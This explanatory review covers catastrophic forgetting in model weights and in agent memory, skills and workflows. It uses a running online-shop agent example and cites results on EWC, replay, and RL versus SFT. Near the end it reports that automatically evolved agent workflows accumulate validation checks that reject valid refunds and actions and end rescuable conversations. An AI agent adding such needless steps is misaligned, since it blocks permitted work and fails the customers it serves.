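Suppose a model has two weights, the old loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and η is 0.1. If the sofa gradient has length 1 and points along the first weight, the step raises the old loss by (0.01/2) × 10 = 0.05. If it points along the second, the step raises the old loss by (0.01/2) × 0.1 = 0.0005. To a first approximation, both steps reduce the sofa loss by 0.1, but the first raises the old loss a hundred times as much as the second.

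The increase in the old loss grows with the square of the distance moved. Ten such steps along the first weight move it by 1 and raise the old loss by 5, a hundred times the increase from one step. Reducing the step size doesn't help if the model then takes more steps to reach the same weights.

Yu and colleagues prove the formula for small steps from a minimum. They present it as a common mechanism for all four channels, but a written workflow or a list of skills has no gradient, so the formula is only an analogy outside the weights. It also leaves out helpful transfer. If the old loss is not yet at its minimum, a step for the new task can reduce it when the two gradients point in similar directions. That could explain why the shop agent got better at mugs while learning about gift cards.

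### Elastic weight consolidation

If changing a model's weights in some directions harms performance on the old task much more than changing them in others, the model can avoid most of the damage by learning along the less harmful directions. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that a large network can probably do this. Many different settings of its weights perform equally well, so a good solution to the new task is likely to lie near the solution to the old one.

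Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), attaches each weight to its old value with something like a spring, which is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. While learning new task B after old task A, the model minimizes

L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (wᵢ − w*ᵢ)²

Here w*ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, taken from the Fisher information. To estimate it, the developer measures how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the log-probability of each answer, then squares these values and averages them. Near a minimum, the average approximates the curvature of the old loss, and it requires only first derivatives, which training computes anyway.

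In the two-weight model, suppose the sofa task is best learned by moving each weight by 1, and its loss is half the squared distance from that point. The sofa loss then starts at 1. Ordinary training moves both weights all the way, which reduces the sofa loss to zero but raises the old loss by 5.05. With λ = 1, EWC moves the first weight by only 0.09 and the second by 0.91. The sofa loss falls to 0.42, while the old loss rises by only 0.08. Two equally stiff springs that limited the old loss to the same rise would reduce the sofa loss only to 0.76.

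Kirkpatrick and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. They used images of handwritten digits and made each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in one fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second, and it forgot more with more training and more tasks. Holding every weight equally firmly to its old value protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest increase in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test in a paper with the same title. They also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, but it made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

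The original team also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games that came up in turn. Human-level play on all ten would earn the top score of 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, and with it the agents learned several games. Other features of the agents helped EWC, including a system for recognizing which game they were playing, a few weights reserved for each game, and separate short-term stores of recent play.

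Evidence from self-training language models is weaker. Yu and colleagues trained two small models on their own correct answers in anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. Adding an EWC-style penalty improved final accuracy by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the model and subject. Gains this small could be partly due to chance, and the dentistry scores don't measure retention because the models learned dentistry last.

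A shop agent may also lack the task boundaries and training data that EWC requires. The method computes each weight's importance when one task ends and another begins, but a shop's sofa orders might build up over months with no clear boundary. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks* explains that computing importance takes an extra pass over the training data. A shop that builds on another company's model usually doesn't have the data from which that model learned its general abilities. The shop would also have to store an old value and an importance for every weight it trains.

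Each new task also adds more springs. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* reports that EWC becomes less able to maintain performance on old tasks as their number grows, because the weights become saturated. In the two-weight model, the network runs out of directions in which it can move the weights without doing much harm to old tasks.

### Replay

Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks into later training. If the developer adds old gift-card conversations to the sofa data, every update depends on both sets of data. As the weights move away from their old values, the loss on the gift-card examples starts to rise, and its gradient pulls the weights back. The pull is strongest in the directions where that loss has the highest curvature.

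Replay therefore works much like EWC. In the two-weight model, minimizing the sum of the old and sofa losses gives exactly the same weights as EWC with λ = 1. In a real network, EWC uses an approximation of the old loss that can become inaccurate as the weights move away from their old values. Replay measures the old loss directly, but only on the examples the developer has kept.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored data would grow with every task. Later results suggest that a small store can be enough. Sun and colleagues kept around 1% or 2% of the training data from each task. Hou and colleagues report an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which language models with 405 million and 10 billion weights continued their pre-training on new text. Mixing in a small share of the original text and temporarily raising the learning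 rate kept the loss of old performance close to negligible.

But replay requires having the old examples and knowing which ones to keep. A shop may have to delete customers' conversations for privacy reasons, and a small random sample may contain none of its rare customs disputes. If the shop can save only a fixed number of conversations, each task's share shrinks as tasks are added. With room for 10,000 conversations, it can keep 1,000 for each of ten tasks, but only 100 for each of a hundred. Saved answers can also go out of date, so replaying last year's conversations about returns would teach the agent last year's return window.

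### Loss of plasticity

A network that keeps training can also become worse at learning, whether or not it remembers its earlier tasks. Dohare and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained image classifiers to tell two kinds of object apart, with a new pair for each task in a long sequence, and measured accuracy on the task just learned. In one test, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model. Forgetting can't explain this fall, because the networks weren't tested on old tasks. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values.

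Sun and colleagues link loss of plasticity to negative transfer, in which knowledge from one task hinders learning on another. Restarting from random weights avoids this but throws away anything useful the network had learned. For each new task, their system briefly tries three starting points: the weights from the latest task, a policy that combines what it learned on all earlier tasks, and random weights. It then starts from whichever does best. Like EWC, the system needs a signal when a new task begins.

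The shop's developer can test for loss of plasticity by giving the same sofa training to the current agent and to a copy from a year ago. If the older copy learns faster or ends up better, the agent has probably lost some of its ability to learn. A retention test would not reveal this, because it scores every new version on a fixed set of earlier tasks.

### Abilities that remain but no longer appear

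An agent sometimes fails an old test even though it retains most of what it learned, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting. After months of handling sofa returns, for example, the shop agent might answer gift-card questions by asking for the item's dimensions, even though it still knows the gift-card rules. Hou and colleagues summarize the finding as showing that part of the measured decline in language models is a recoverable loss of alignment with the task, and that the underlying knowledge survives. Freezing the model's bottom layers, those nearest the input, during later training largely prevents spurious forgetting.

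Hetherington and Seidenberg's relearning test can help show whether the agent still has the knowledge it seems to have lost. The developer trains the agent on a few gift-card examples and then tests it on different ones. A quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there, but only if a similar model that never learned about gift cards improves much less from the same examples. Otherwise, the task may just be easy to learn. The customer gets a wrong answer in either case, but the problem is much easier to fix if the knowledge remains.

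### Facts the agent should discard

A rise in loss on an old task counts as a failure only if the task's old answers are still correct. If the shop shortens its return window and the agent correctly applies the new one, a retention test with last year's answers would count this as forgetting. The test therefore needs new answers whenever the rules change.

EWC can't make this distinction, so it protects weights that supported the old answers whether or not those answers are still true. *Hidden Markov Neural Networks* criticizes EWC and related methods because they guard against forgetting but have no way to avoid keeping outdated information. For the return window, the developer may have to weaken EWC's penalty or give the new examples more weight.

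### Forgetting as inconsistency

Sanati and colleagues propose a definition of forgetting that doesn't depend on scores for earlier tasks. They imagine a learner that trains on data generated from its own predictions. These data contain nothing new to the learner, so on average they should leave its predictions unchanged. If the predictions do change on average, the learner has lost information.

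A learner that has seen the equivalent of one fraud in ten refund requests estimates a 10% chance that the next request is fraudulent. The estimate rises to 2/11, or 18.2%, if that request is fraudulent and falls to 1/11, or 9.1%, if it is honest. The learner currently gives these outcomes chances of 10% and 90%, so the average of the updated estimates is 0.1 × 18.2% + 0.9 × 9.1% = 10%, which matches its current estimate and makes it consistent.

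Now suppose another learner also starts at 10% but moves to 12% after a fraud and 8% after an honest request. Its average updated estimate is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 8% = 8.4%. It has become less wary of fraud by training on nothing but its own expectations. Sanati and colleagues call the size of this change the propensity to forget:

Γₖ = D(q ‖ q*ₖ)

Here q is the learner's original prediction about the future, q*ₖ is its average prediction after k updates on its own simulated data, and D is a measure of distance such as KL divergence. For the second learner's one-step change from 10% to 8.4%, the KL divergence is about 0.0016 nats.

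A learner that follows the rules of probability exactly, known as a Bayesian learner, provably has a propensity to forget of zero, even if its model of the world is wrong. Such a learner changes its beliefs with every observation, so a change in a learner's internal numbers isn't in itself forgetting. Neural networks trained in the usual way forgot by this measure in all the tests, including tests where the data never shifted. In a small classifier, the measure jumped when the task changed. In a regression test, the networks that learned most efficiently were not those that forgot least, apparently because a network with limited capacity has to give up some old information to take in new.

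The definition can detect a fault in how an agent learns before any old test score falls. It also connects forgetting with self-training, since a model that trains on its own outputs actually carries out the definition's hypothetical procedure. Sanati and colleagues call this a "tautological" explanation of why such models degrade. It is tautological because their definition counts any average change from unfiltered self-generated data as forgetting, even one that makes the predictions more accurate. Explaining why the change is usually harmful takes a further argument.

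The two definitions can also give different results. Suppose a Bayesian learner assumes that the whole shop has one fraud rate, but the true rates are 2% for mugs and 20% for sofas. After learning about mugs it estimates roughly 2%, and after seeing as many sofa requests it estimates about 11%. Its predictions for mugs are now much worse, so its loss on the old task has risen, but its propensity to forget is still zero because it updated correctly given its mistaken assumption. The shop's owners would want to know about the worse predictions, and only a test on mugs would reveal them.

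## How much language models forget when trained on one task after another

Language models do forget, but seldom as completely as McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot its sums. Yun Luo and colleagues reported such forgetting in 2023 in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, an early study of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one task after another. Since 2025, the main dispute has been whether reinforcement learning (RL) protects a model from forgetting. The answer matters to the shop's developer, who could teach the agent about sofas either by training it on staff replies (SFT) or by rewarding good replies that it writes itself (RL).

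### The evidence that RL forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights. They trained separate copies on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For SFT in maths and chemistry, stronger models wrote the example answers and the researchers kept correct ones. For RL, they used GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They tested every copy on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming.

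A gentle SFT run forgets less than an aggressive one but also learns less, so comparing one SFT run with one RL run would show little. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As the new skill improved, scores on the old benchmarks stayed almost level with RL but fell with SFT. They fell most sharply when the new skill was maths, where even a small gain came with a large loss on the old benchmarks. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a robot model with seven billion weights to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

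A wrong answer format alone could have lowered the scores, so the researchers compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs internally before and after training. On a scale where 1 means the same structure, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, so SFT had changed more than the format of the answers. Both models had learned the new task about equally well.

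The researchers also looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best they found was the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained model, averaged over questions from the new task. They examined it most closely in a small network that labelled pictures of clothing and judged whether handwritten digits were odd or even. The network gave its odd-or-even judgement by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different sets of answers could earn a perfect score. The researchers then trained the network only on digits and measured how much worse it became at labelling clothing.

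In the small network, a single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fitted both the RL and SFT runs and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The size of the change in the weights was a much poorer predictor, with an R² of 0.58 even when the researchers weighted each change by its importance to the old task, as EWC does. For the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71.

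If KL divergence is what matters, SFT should cause little forgetting when its examples require little change in the model's output probabilities. Suppose the network labels an image of a 4 as "4" half the time, "2" a quarter of the time and "7" a quarter of the time, and that "4" and "2" both count as correct. The correct labels that change the network least are "4" two-thirds of the time and "2" one-third of the time, because they keep the old ratio between the two. Shenfeld and colleagues constructed such labels for every image, and SFT on them caused less forgetting than RL did. This is good evidence that RL's advantage comes from the answers it trains on. But constructing such labels requires the probability of every correct answer, which is easy to list when the answers are ten digits but impossible when they are replies to customers.

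### Why a model's own samples keep it close

Suppose that when a mug arrives cracked, the shop agent offers a refund 60% of the time, store credit 15% and a replacement 5%, and refuses to help the other 20%. The owners accept anything except a refusal. In a simple form of RL, the agent writes replies, the developer discards the refusals, and training makes the rest more likely. The agent then moves towards 75% refunds, 18.75% store credit and 6.25% replacements, which is the same ratio between the three as before.

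This policy is closer to the old one than any other policy that never refuses. Its KL divergence, measured from new to old, is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. If the developer instead used SFT on transcripts from staff who always sent a replacement, the agent would also never refuse, but the divergence would be ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. SFT moves the agent towards whatever the examples contain, while RL can only reinforce replies that the agent already gives.

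Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated steps of this kind lead to the closest successful policy, provided that rewards are 0 or 1 and the set of possible policies has a convenient geometric form. Neural networks generally lack that form, so for them the theorem suggests a tendency but doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also uses the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence from old to new. This difference seems minor, since the new-to-old divergence predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment, with an R² of 0.93.

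RL also differs from SFT in that it can make wrong answers less likely, not just right ones more likely. To separate this effect from that of the data's source, the researchers trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods. Models that learned only from their own correct answers, generated anew throughout training, forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO. Models that learned from other models' right and wrong answers forgot about as much as those trained with SFT. Forgetting depended more on the source of the data than on the use of wrong answers.

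Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion weights. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, then tested it on the other tasks, further maths problems and two safety tests. On the arithmetic game, SFT raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 25.5 percentage points and lowered its average on the other tests by 36.4. GRPO raised accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss elsewhere. The contrast was weaker for instruction following, where the model gained 25.2 points on the task and lost 27.8 on the other tests with SFT, compared with a gain of 18.4 and a loss of 3.4 with GRPO.

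Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that RL forgets less, in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, but they attributed this to how certain RL methods calculate the advantage, which is an answer's reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation with REINFORCE, an older method without such a calculation. It usually learned less than GRPO but still forgot far less than SFT. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. These results and the chemistry experiment suggest that on-policy data is the main reason RL forgets less.

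The data also have to come from a recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues trained some models on correct answers that the models had written before training began, and these models forgot a lot. Models that wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the new task. A developer could therefore avoid much of the forgetting without generating new answers at every step.

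The poor result with old answers doesn't fit the KL explanation neatly. Those answers came from the starting model with the wrong ones removed, which is the closest distribution according to the proof. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed set makes a model copy those particular answers and lose the variety of the starting model. Chen and colleagues also report that KL divergence did not always track forgetting in their experiments.

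### What the theory assumes

Chen and colleagues illustrated the difference between the methods with two bell curves, one representing old knowledge and the other the new task. When the model was also a single bell curve, it had to move away from the old curve to reach the new one. RL then forgot slightly more than SFT, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old curve compared with 0.64 once both had learned the new task equally well. When the model had two curves, RL could move one and leave the other almost unchanged, while SFT lost 0.12. In this illustration, RL protected old knowledge only when the model had a second curve to fit to the new task.

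Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Let β be the share of its probability that a model gives to old behaviour. If old and new behaviour do not overlap and the model already represents both perfectly, its loss under SFT on new data alone is

ln(1/(1 − β)) + a constant

At β = 0.5 the first term is 0.69, and it reaches its minimum of zero only at β = 0, so training removes the old behaviour completely, even though the model had learned it perfectly. If replay is used and a tenth of the training data are old examples, the best β is 0.1.

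For RL, the theory assumes the model is trained to match a target that already contains some share of the old behaviour. Training keeps that share because the target includes it, and any damage to the old behaviour shrinks exponentially as the old and new behaviours grow further apart. A reward that counts only success on the new task, as in *RL's Razor*, provides no such target, so the theory does not explain why RL forgot so little there. The theory also treats all of a model's replies as competing for the same probability. But a shop agent can see whether a customer is asking about a gift card or a sofa, so it could in principle learn one answer without giving up the other. The theory's result for SFT is firmer, and it shows that training on new data alone does not reward a model for keeping old behaviour.

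### Five unfamiliar tasks in a row

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests were too easy. Lai and colleagues, for example, used datasets released two to seven years before the model they trained. The model's original training may have included similar material, which would make the skills easier to keep. Luo and colleagues instead chose five datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medical images, navigation, mathematics with diagrams, visual puzzles and financial charts. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take both pictures and text, on the five tasks in turn. The table shows accuracy for the version with four billion weights.

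| Training method | Average when each task was just learned | Average after all five tasks | Average loss on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 28 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 14 points |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 8 points |
| GSPO, a later RL method | 70.1% | 55.9% | 18 points |

The last column follows from the other two, since the model has no time to forget the fifth task. RL reduced forgetting compared with SFT but did not prevent it. Scores fell about twice as much with SFT as with GRPO, and about one and a half times as much as with GSPO. But after all five tasks, the model trained with GRPO got 15% on navigation, below the 21% it had scored before any training.

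General abilities also declined. The average score across a range of other picture-and-text tests fell from 59.5% before training to 53.1% with GRPO, 50.9% with GSPO and 44.9% with SFT. By contrast, Shenfeld and colleagues found that benchmark scores stayed nearly level after RL on a single new task.

### Measuring drift on the old tasks

Luo and colleagues trace the problem to which questions developers use to measure KL divergence. The usual penalty in GRPO compares the new model with a reference model on questions from the current task. During training on sofa questions, the penalty would not detect a change in the agent's replies about gift cards unless the two kinds of question were similar enough.

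They prove that drift on an old task limits how much performance on that task can change. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, H the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D the mean KL divergence per token. D runs from the old model to the new one, on the old task's questions and with each response as the old model would have begun it. Then

loss on the old task ≤ B · √(H · D/2)

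The average reward can fall by no more than B times the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality limits that difference to the square root of half the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole responses. That divergence is the sum of the per-token divergences, or H · D.

The bound is very loose. With B = 1 and D = 0.0002, it allows a loss of 0.10 for responses of 100 tokens and 0.32 for responses of 1,000. If D rises to 0.002, the bound at 1,000 tokens is 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so it rules out no possible loss. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.01 at that length would require D to be below 0.0000002.

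The bound establishes that a model cannot forget an old task if its behaviour on that task does not change. A large D doesn't show that a model has forgotten, since harmless changes also raise it. The bound doesn't estimate the actual loss or prove that KL divergence on the new task is a bad predictor.

The two sides disagree less on this point than their papers' titles suggest. Luo and colleagues write that *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), partly credits the KL penalty for RL's advantage, but that paper's language-model experiments used no KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues proposed measuring KL divergence on the new task because a general model has too many old tasks to check. A shop cares about fewer tasks, so its developer can measure forgetting directly with a retention test.

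Luo and colleagues' remedy, continual policy optimization (CPO), works without old data. After each task, it adds the weights that changed most to a protected list, and later training penalizes changing them again. It resembles EWC but estimates each weight's importance from how much it has changed, which takes little computation. On the model with four billion weights, average accuracy after all five tasks was 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for GSPO, the best of the other RL methods. Accuracy on the first four tasks fell by about 3 points on average. General ability also ended higher than before training, at 64.3%.

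Much of this gain comes from the choice of weights, since protecting the same number of random weights gave a final average of only 56.2%. The form of the penalty also matters. CPO's penalty grows in proportion to the distance a weight moves, which keeps most protected weights nearly still. A penalty that grows with the square of the distance allows many small changes and gave a final average of 57.4%.

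### Which conditions make the difference

The number of tasks alone doesn't explain why Luo and colleagues found so much forgetting. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used RL to train robot models on sequences of tasks such as moving and arranging objects, without any special protection for earlier tasks. The models forgot very little, even over a sequence of 30 tasks. But these tasks were much more alike than reading a medical image and finding a route are.

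Hu and colleagues also show that RL only partly explains the low forgetting. Their main recipe combined RL, a large pretrained model with seven billion weights, and a low-rank adapter. On one set of tasks, average forgetting was 0.3 percentage points with all three. It rose to 78.7 points when they replaced RL with SFT, and to 40.9 when they kept RL but trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

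Replacing the large model with a pretrained network of 12 million weights gave average forgetting of 11.4 points. This figure understates how poorly the small network did, because its success rate finished at only 13.1%, almost 54 points below its starting level, and it had little left to lose. The full recipe finished at 81.2%.

The adapter could have protected the robots largely by making smaller changes to the weights. Its low rank does not seem to be the reason, because an adapter of rank 512 changed the weights in about as many independent directions, on average, as training all of them did, yet forgetting was only 0.6 points. Full training made changes roughly ten times as large overall, with the most complex ones concentrated in certain layers.

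An adapter isn't always necessary, though. In *RL's Razor*, the weight changes were full-rank under every method, but RL still preserved old abilities after one new task. The robot results suggest that an adapter matters more as training continues over several tasks. Protective methods can also reduce performance when there is little forgetting to prevent. On the same robot tasks, EWC lowered the final success rate from 81.2% to 66.1% because it restricted what the model could learn.

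The proof in *RL's Razor* gives a reason to expect more forgetting when a model is trained on an unfamiliar task. If the starting model answers correctly with probability p, the closest policy that always succeeds has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from it. At 80%, as in the example of the cracked mug, this is 0.22 nats. At 21%, the starting accuracy on Luo and colleagues' navigation task, it averages at least 1.57 nats. So when starting accuracy is low, RL may have to change the model a lot to reach even the closest solution.

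A low starting score on the new task can't fully explain forgetting. Llama 3.1 8B gained 60.4 points on Chen and colleagues' arithmetic game, so it must have started below 40%, yet it lost nothing on the other tests. Luo and colleagues' tasks differ from those in earlier work in novelty, variety and number, so their results don't show how much each contributes to forgetting. Most plausibly, RL usually preserves old abilities after one new task or a series of similar ones, but a series of unfamiliar and dissimilar tasks can still cause forgetting.

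Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TSRL*, ran the test closest to the shop's situation. They trained agents with seven billion weights on household tasks in a text-based world and on finding and buying products in a simulated online shop. An agent that learned shopping first succeeded on 64.3% of shopping tasks. After it learned the household tasks, it succeeded on 65.0% with GRPO and 29.4% with SFT. In the opposite order, household success went from 74.4% to 74.2% with GRPO and to 69.3% with SFT.

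RL cannot reinforce a good answer that the agent never produces. Fu and colleagues' method gives the agent an expert example only when all eight attempts at a task fail, and it reduces the weight of these examples over time. When the agent learned shopping second, the method raised shopping success from 70.0% with GRPO to 74.5%, and household success was 75.5%. A developer could likewise use staff replies as examples only for the sofa questions that the agent repeatedly gets wrong.

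### Models above ten billion weights

Most of these experiments used models with eight billion weights or fewer. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights on the chemistry questions, but only with SFT. It started with better general abilities than the versions with three and seven billion weights, but it still lost a substantial part of them in reaching high accuracy on chemistry.

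Fu and colleagues compared SFT and RL on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained it to answer difficult questions by searching the web, then measured forgetting with two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Before this training, the model scored 18.4% on AIME 2024 and 11.5% on AIME 2025. SFT lowered these scores to 11.3% and 10.0%, while RL lowered the 2024 score to 13.3% and raised the 2025 score to 16.7%. The average over both competitions stayed at about 15% with RL and fell to 10.7% with SFT.

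This is weak evidence for RL's advantage at that size. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and RL's two results point in opposite directions. The model also learned only one new task, whereas Luo and colleagues found forgetting in models of at most eight billion weights trained on five tasks in sequence. The 32-billion comparison therefore does not test whether a larger model would withstand such a sequence.

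## Forgetting in an agent's memory, skills and workflow

An agent whose weights never change can still lose an ability that depends on something outside the model. The shop agent, for example, may handle customs disputes well only because it once wrote a note on how to handle them. If that note disappears or stops reaching the model, the agent may handle the next dispute as badly as it handled the first.

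Yu and colleagues, who trained small models on medical questions, also had agents adapt by changing their skills, memory and workflow. In each case, they compared ordinary adaptation with a version that protected what the agent had already learned.

### Evictions from a full skill library

Yu and colleagues' agents had room for 30 skills, each a written procedure for one kind of problem. When a new skill exceeded the limit, the library deleted the skill that the agent had used least often. Suppose the shop agent follows the same rule with room for only four skills:

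| Event | Skills afterwards, with number of uses |
|---|---|
| Before the shop sells sofas | damaged items 60, exchanges 40, gift cards 12, customs disputes 3 |
| The agent writes a skill for sofa collections | damaged items 60, exchanges 40, gift cards 12, sofa collections 0 |
| A month passes | damaged items 70, exchanges 45, sofa collections 25, gift cards 13 |
| The agent writes a skill for torn covers | damaged items 70, exchanges 45, sofa collections 25, torn covers 0 |
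| A month later, a customs dispute goes badly and the agent writes that skill again | damaged items 80, exchanges 50, sofa collections 50, customs disputes 0 |

The last step deletes the skill for torn covers, which had 9 uses by then. The new customs skill now has the lowest count, so it will probably be deleted next. The agent can relearn how to handle customs disputes every few months and never keep the skill, because the rule is based only on how often the agent used a skill and doesn't account for what the shop loses without it.

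In the experiment, agents learned algebra, then geometry, then number theory, using 500 problems per subject. Skills for number theory gradually displaced those for geometry. The protected library merged similar skills to make room and kept those with a good record from being deleted. After all three subjects, agents with the protected library scored between 0.3 and 2.6 percentage points higher, depending on the subject and model.

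These gaps are weak evidence that protection prevented forgetting. The two largest, 2.4 and 2.6 points, were in number theory, which the agents learned last and had no chance to forget. In geometry, where the evictions occurred, the gaps were only 0.4 and 0.3 points. The algebra gaps of 1.6 and 1.8 points are about one standard error of the difference between two independent scores on 1,000 problems, the most the researchers used per subject. They also report that algebra scores kept falling as unprotected agents moved to later subjects, so some forgetting probably occurred. But the protected library may have helped mainly by being better organized.

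### Notes that no longer reach the model

A larger library avoids evictions, but more notes then compete for retrieval. An agent with many notes usually gives the model only a few, such as the five most similar to the customer's message. Suppose a note about refunding gift cards used to rank second for the question "Can I get my money back?" If the agent then writes six notes about sofa refunds that match the question more closely, the gift-card note falls to eighth, and the agent no longer gives it to the model even though it is still in memory.

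*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) isolates this effect in a series of code-repair tasks. The experiment kept the proposed skills, acceptance decisions and completed tasks the same, and varied only which skills the agent could retrieve for which tasks. That alone determined whether a skill useful for one family of tasks raised or lowered overall performance. The suggested remedy is to retrieve each skill only for tasks in its own family, so that a skill for sofas can't displace one for gift cards. This requires the agent to recognize which family a request belongs to.

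### Ageing with fixed weights

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, measured several kinds of memory loss over simulated deployments of 50 sessions. They planted facts in an agent's conversations, added similar facts about other people or projects, and revised some values. Between the 8th and 50th sessions, they stopped ten times to ask the agent questions with known answers. The table shows results for five of their ten memory designs, all using the model gpt-6-luna.

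| Memory design | Facts missing from memory at the end | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Revised facts answered with another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all conversations and retrieve passages | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Let the model manage its own notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Summarize | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Consolidate repeatedly | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
| Extract facts and retrieve them (Mem0) | 8% | 18 points | 35% |

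The first design never deletes anything, and the facts in the second column of figures never changed, so its 37-point fall comes from stored entries competing at retrieval. With the weaker gpt-4o-mini, it seldom said it didn't know and increasingly gave someone else's value. A shop's agent could quote one customer's refund to another this way.

Summaries and consolidation lose information for a different reason. The agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what anyone will ask. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can drop the exact identifier or date that a later action needs and still do well on general tests of recall. It can also drop a rule of conduct, such as a limit on refunds. The 97% in the table is not all forgetting, because the measure also counts facts that the agent never stored.

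A better model helps only with the memory tasks it does itself. When each model managed its own notes, gpt-4o-mini ended with 76% of the facts missing and gpt-6-luna with 9%. When the models only read passages that a search had chosen, both showed the same 37-point fall.

Replacing the model can itself make an agent's memory lose facts. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues had a different model take over writing each memory, while the original model kept answering the questions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had started the memory and it was repeatedly consolidated, the replacement removed a further 64% of the facts held early on, compared with a run without a replacement. Losses generally moved towards the new model's usual level, even if the new model was stronger overall. Memories that the agent searched, whether for passages or for extracted facts, barely changed. A shop that upgrades its agent's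 model should therefore check what happens to the notes over the following weeks.

A tester can help locate the fault by changing what the agent is given. Suppose the agent answers 60% of gift-card questions correctly in normal use. The tester first gives it the relevant notes from its own memory, and accuracy rises to 85%. The tester then gives it the original conversations instead, and accuracy rises to 95%. Retrieval accounts for 25 points of the error, writing the notes for 10, and the model's use of the information for the remaining 5. Zhu and colleagues treat such figures only as a guide to which stage needs repair, because the stages can affect one another.

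Tests that use direct questions probably understate the problem. Accuracy fell when the same questions were recast as tasks that implicitly required a remembered fact, such as drafting an email to "my gym". The agent usually produced a complete-looking draft with the detail missing or wrong, and only occasionally asked the user for it.

Yu and colleagues tested agents that keep notes on strategies for solving problems. The agents, which used GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o mini, built up notes on three areas of mathematics and then updated them while working on geometry. Average accuracy on the old areas was 83.9% before geometry. It fell to 81.6% with ordinary updates and to 83.3% when notes that had repeatedly succeeded were protected from deletion and rewriting. Before rounding, the average loss was 2.3 points without protection and 0.7 with it. With 200 problems for each area and model, that is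 about 28 extra wrong answers without protection and 8 with it. The direction fits the other evidence, but the experiment used a single random seed and the paper reports no error bars.

### Workflows that gather checks

A workflow can make an agent worse at simple tasks by adding steps. Suppose the shop agent sometimes sends a courier to the wrong address when it arranges a sofa exchange. After each failure, an automatic search adds a check, first of the address, then of the order total, and so on. If each of six checks wrongly stops 3% of valid refunds, independently of the others, only 0.97⁶, or 83%, get through. An agent that used to handle 95% of refunds for cracked mugs correctly would now handle 79%. The search won't detect this if it scores only sofa exchanges, where the checks may prevent more errors than they cause.

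Yu and colleagues observed this pattern with EvoAgentX, a system in which a language model rewrites a workflow after reading about failed attempts. They used τ²-Bench, a test for customer-service agents at an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They took a workflow built on simple tasks and adapted it to complex tasks for up to three rounds, with and without protection. In the protected version, the model that rewrote the workflow also received a description of the original's aims, output requirements and ways of avoiding failure. The unprotected version accumulated validation steps that rejected unusual but valid actions or ended conversations that the agent could have rescued.

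| GPT-5.1, after adaptation | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks, average | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Complex tasks, average | 23.9% | 33.4% |

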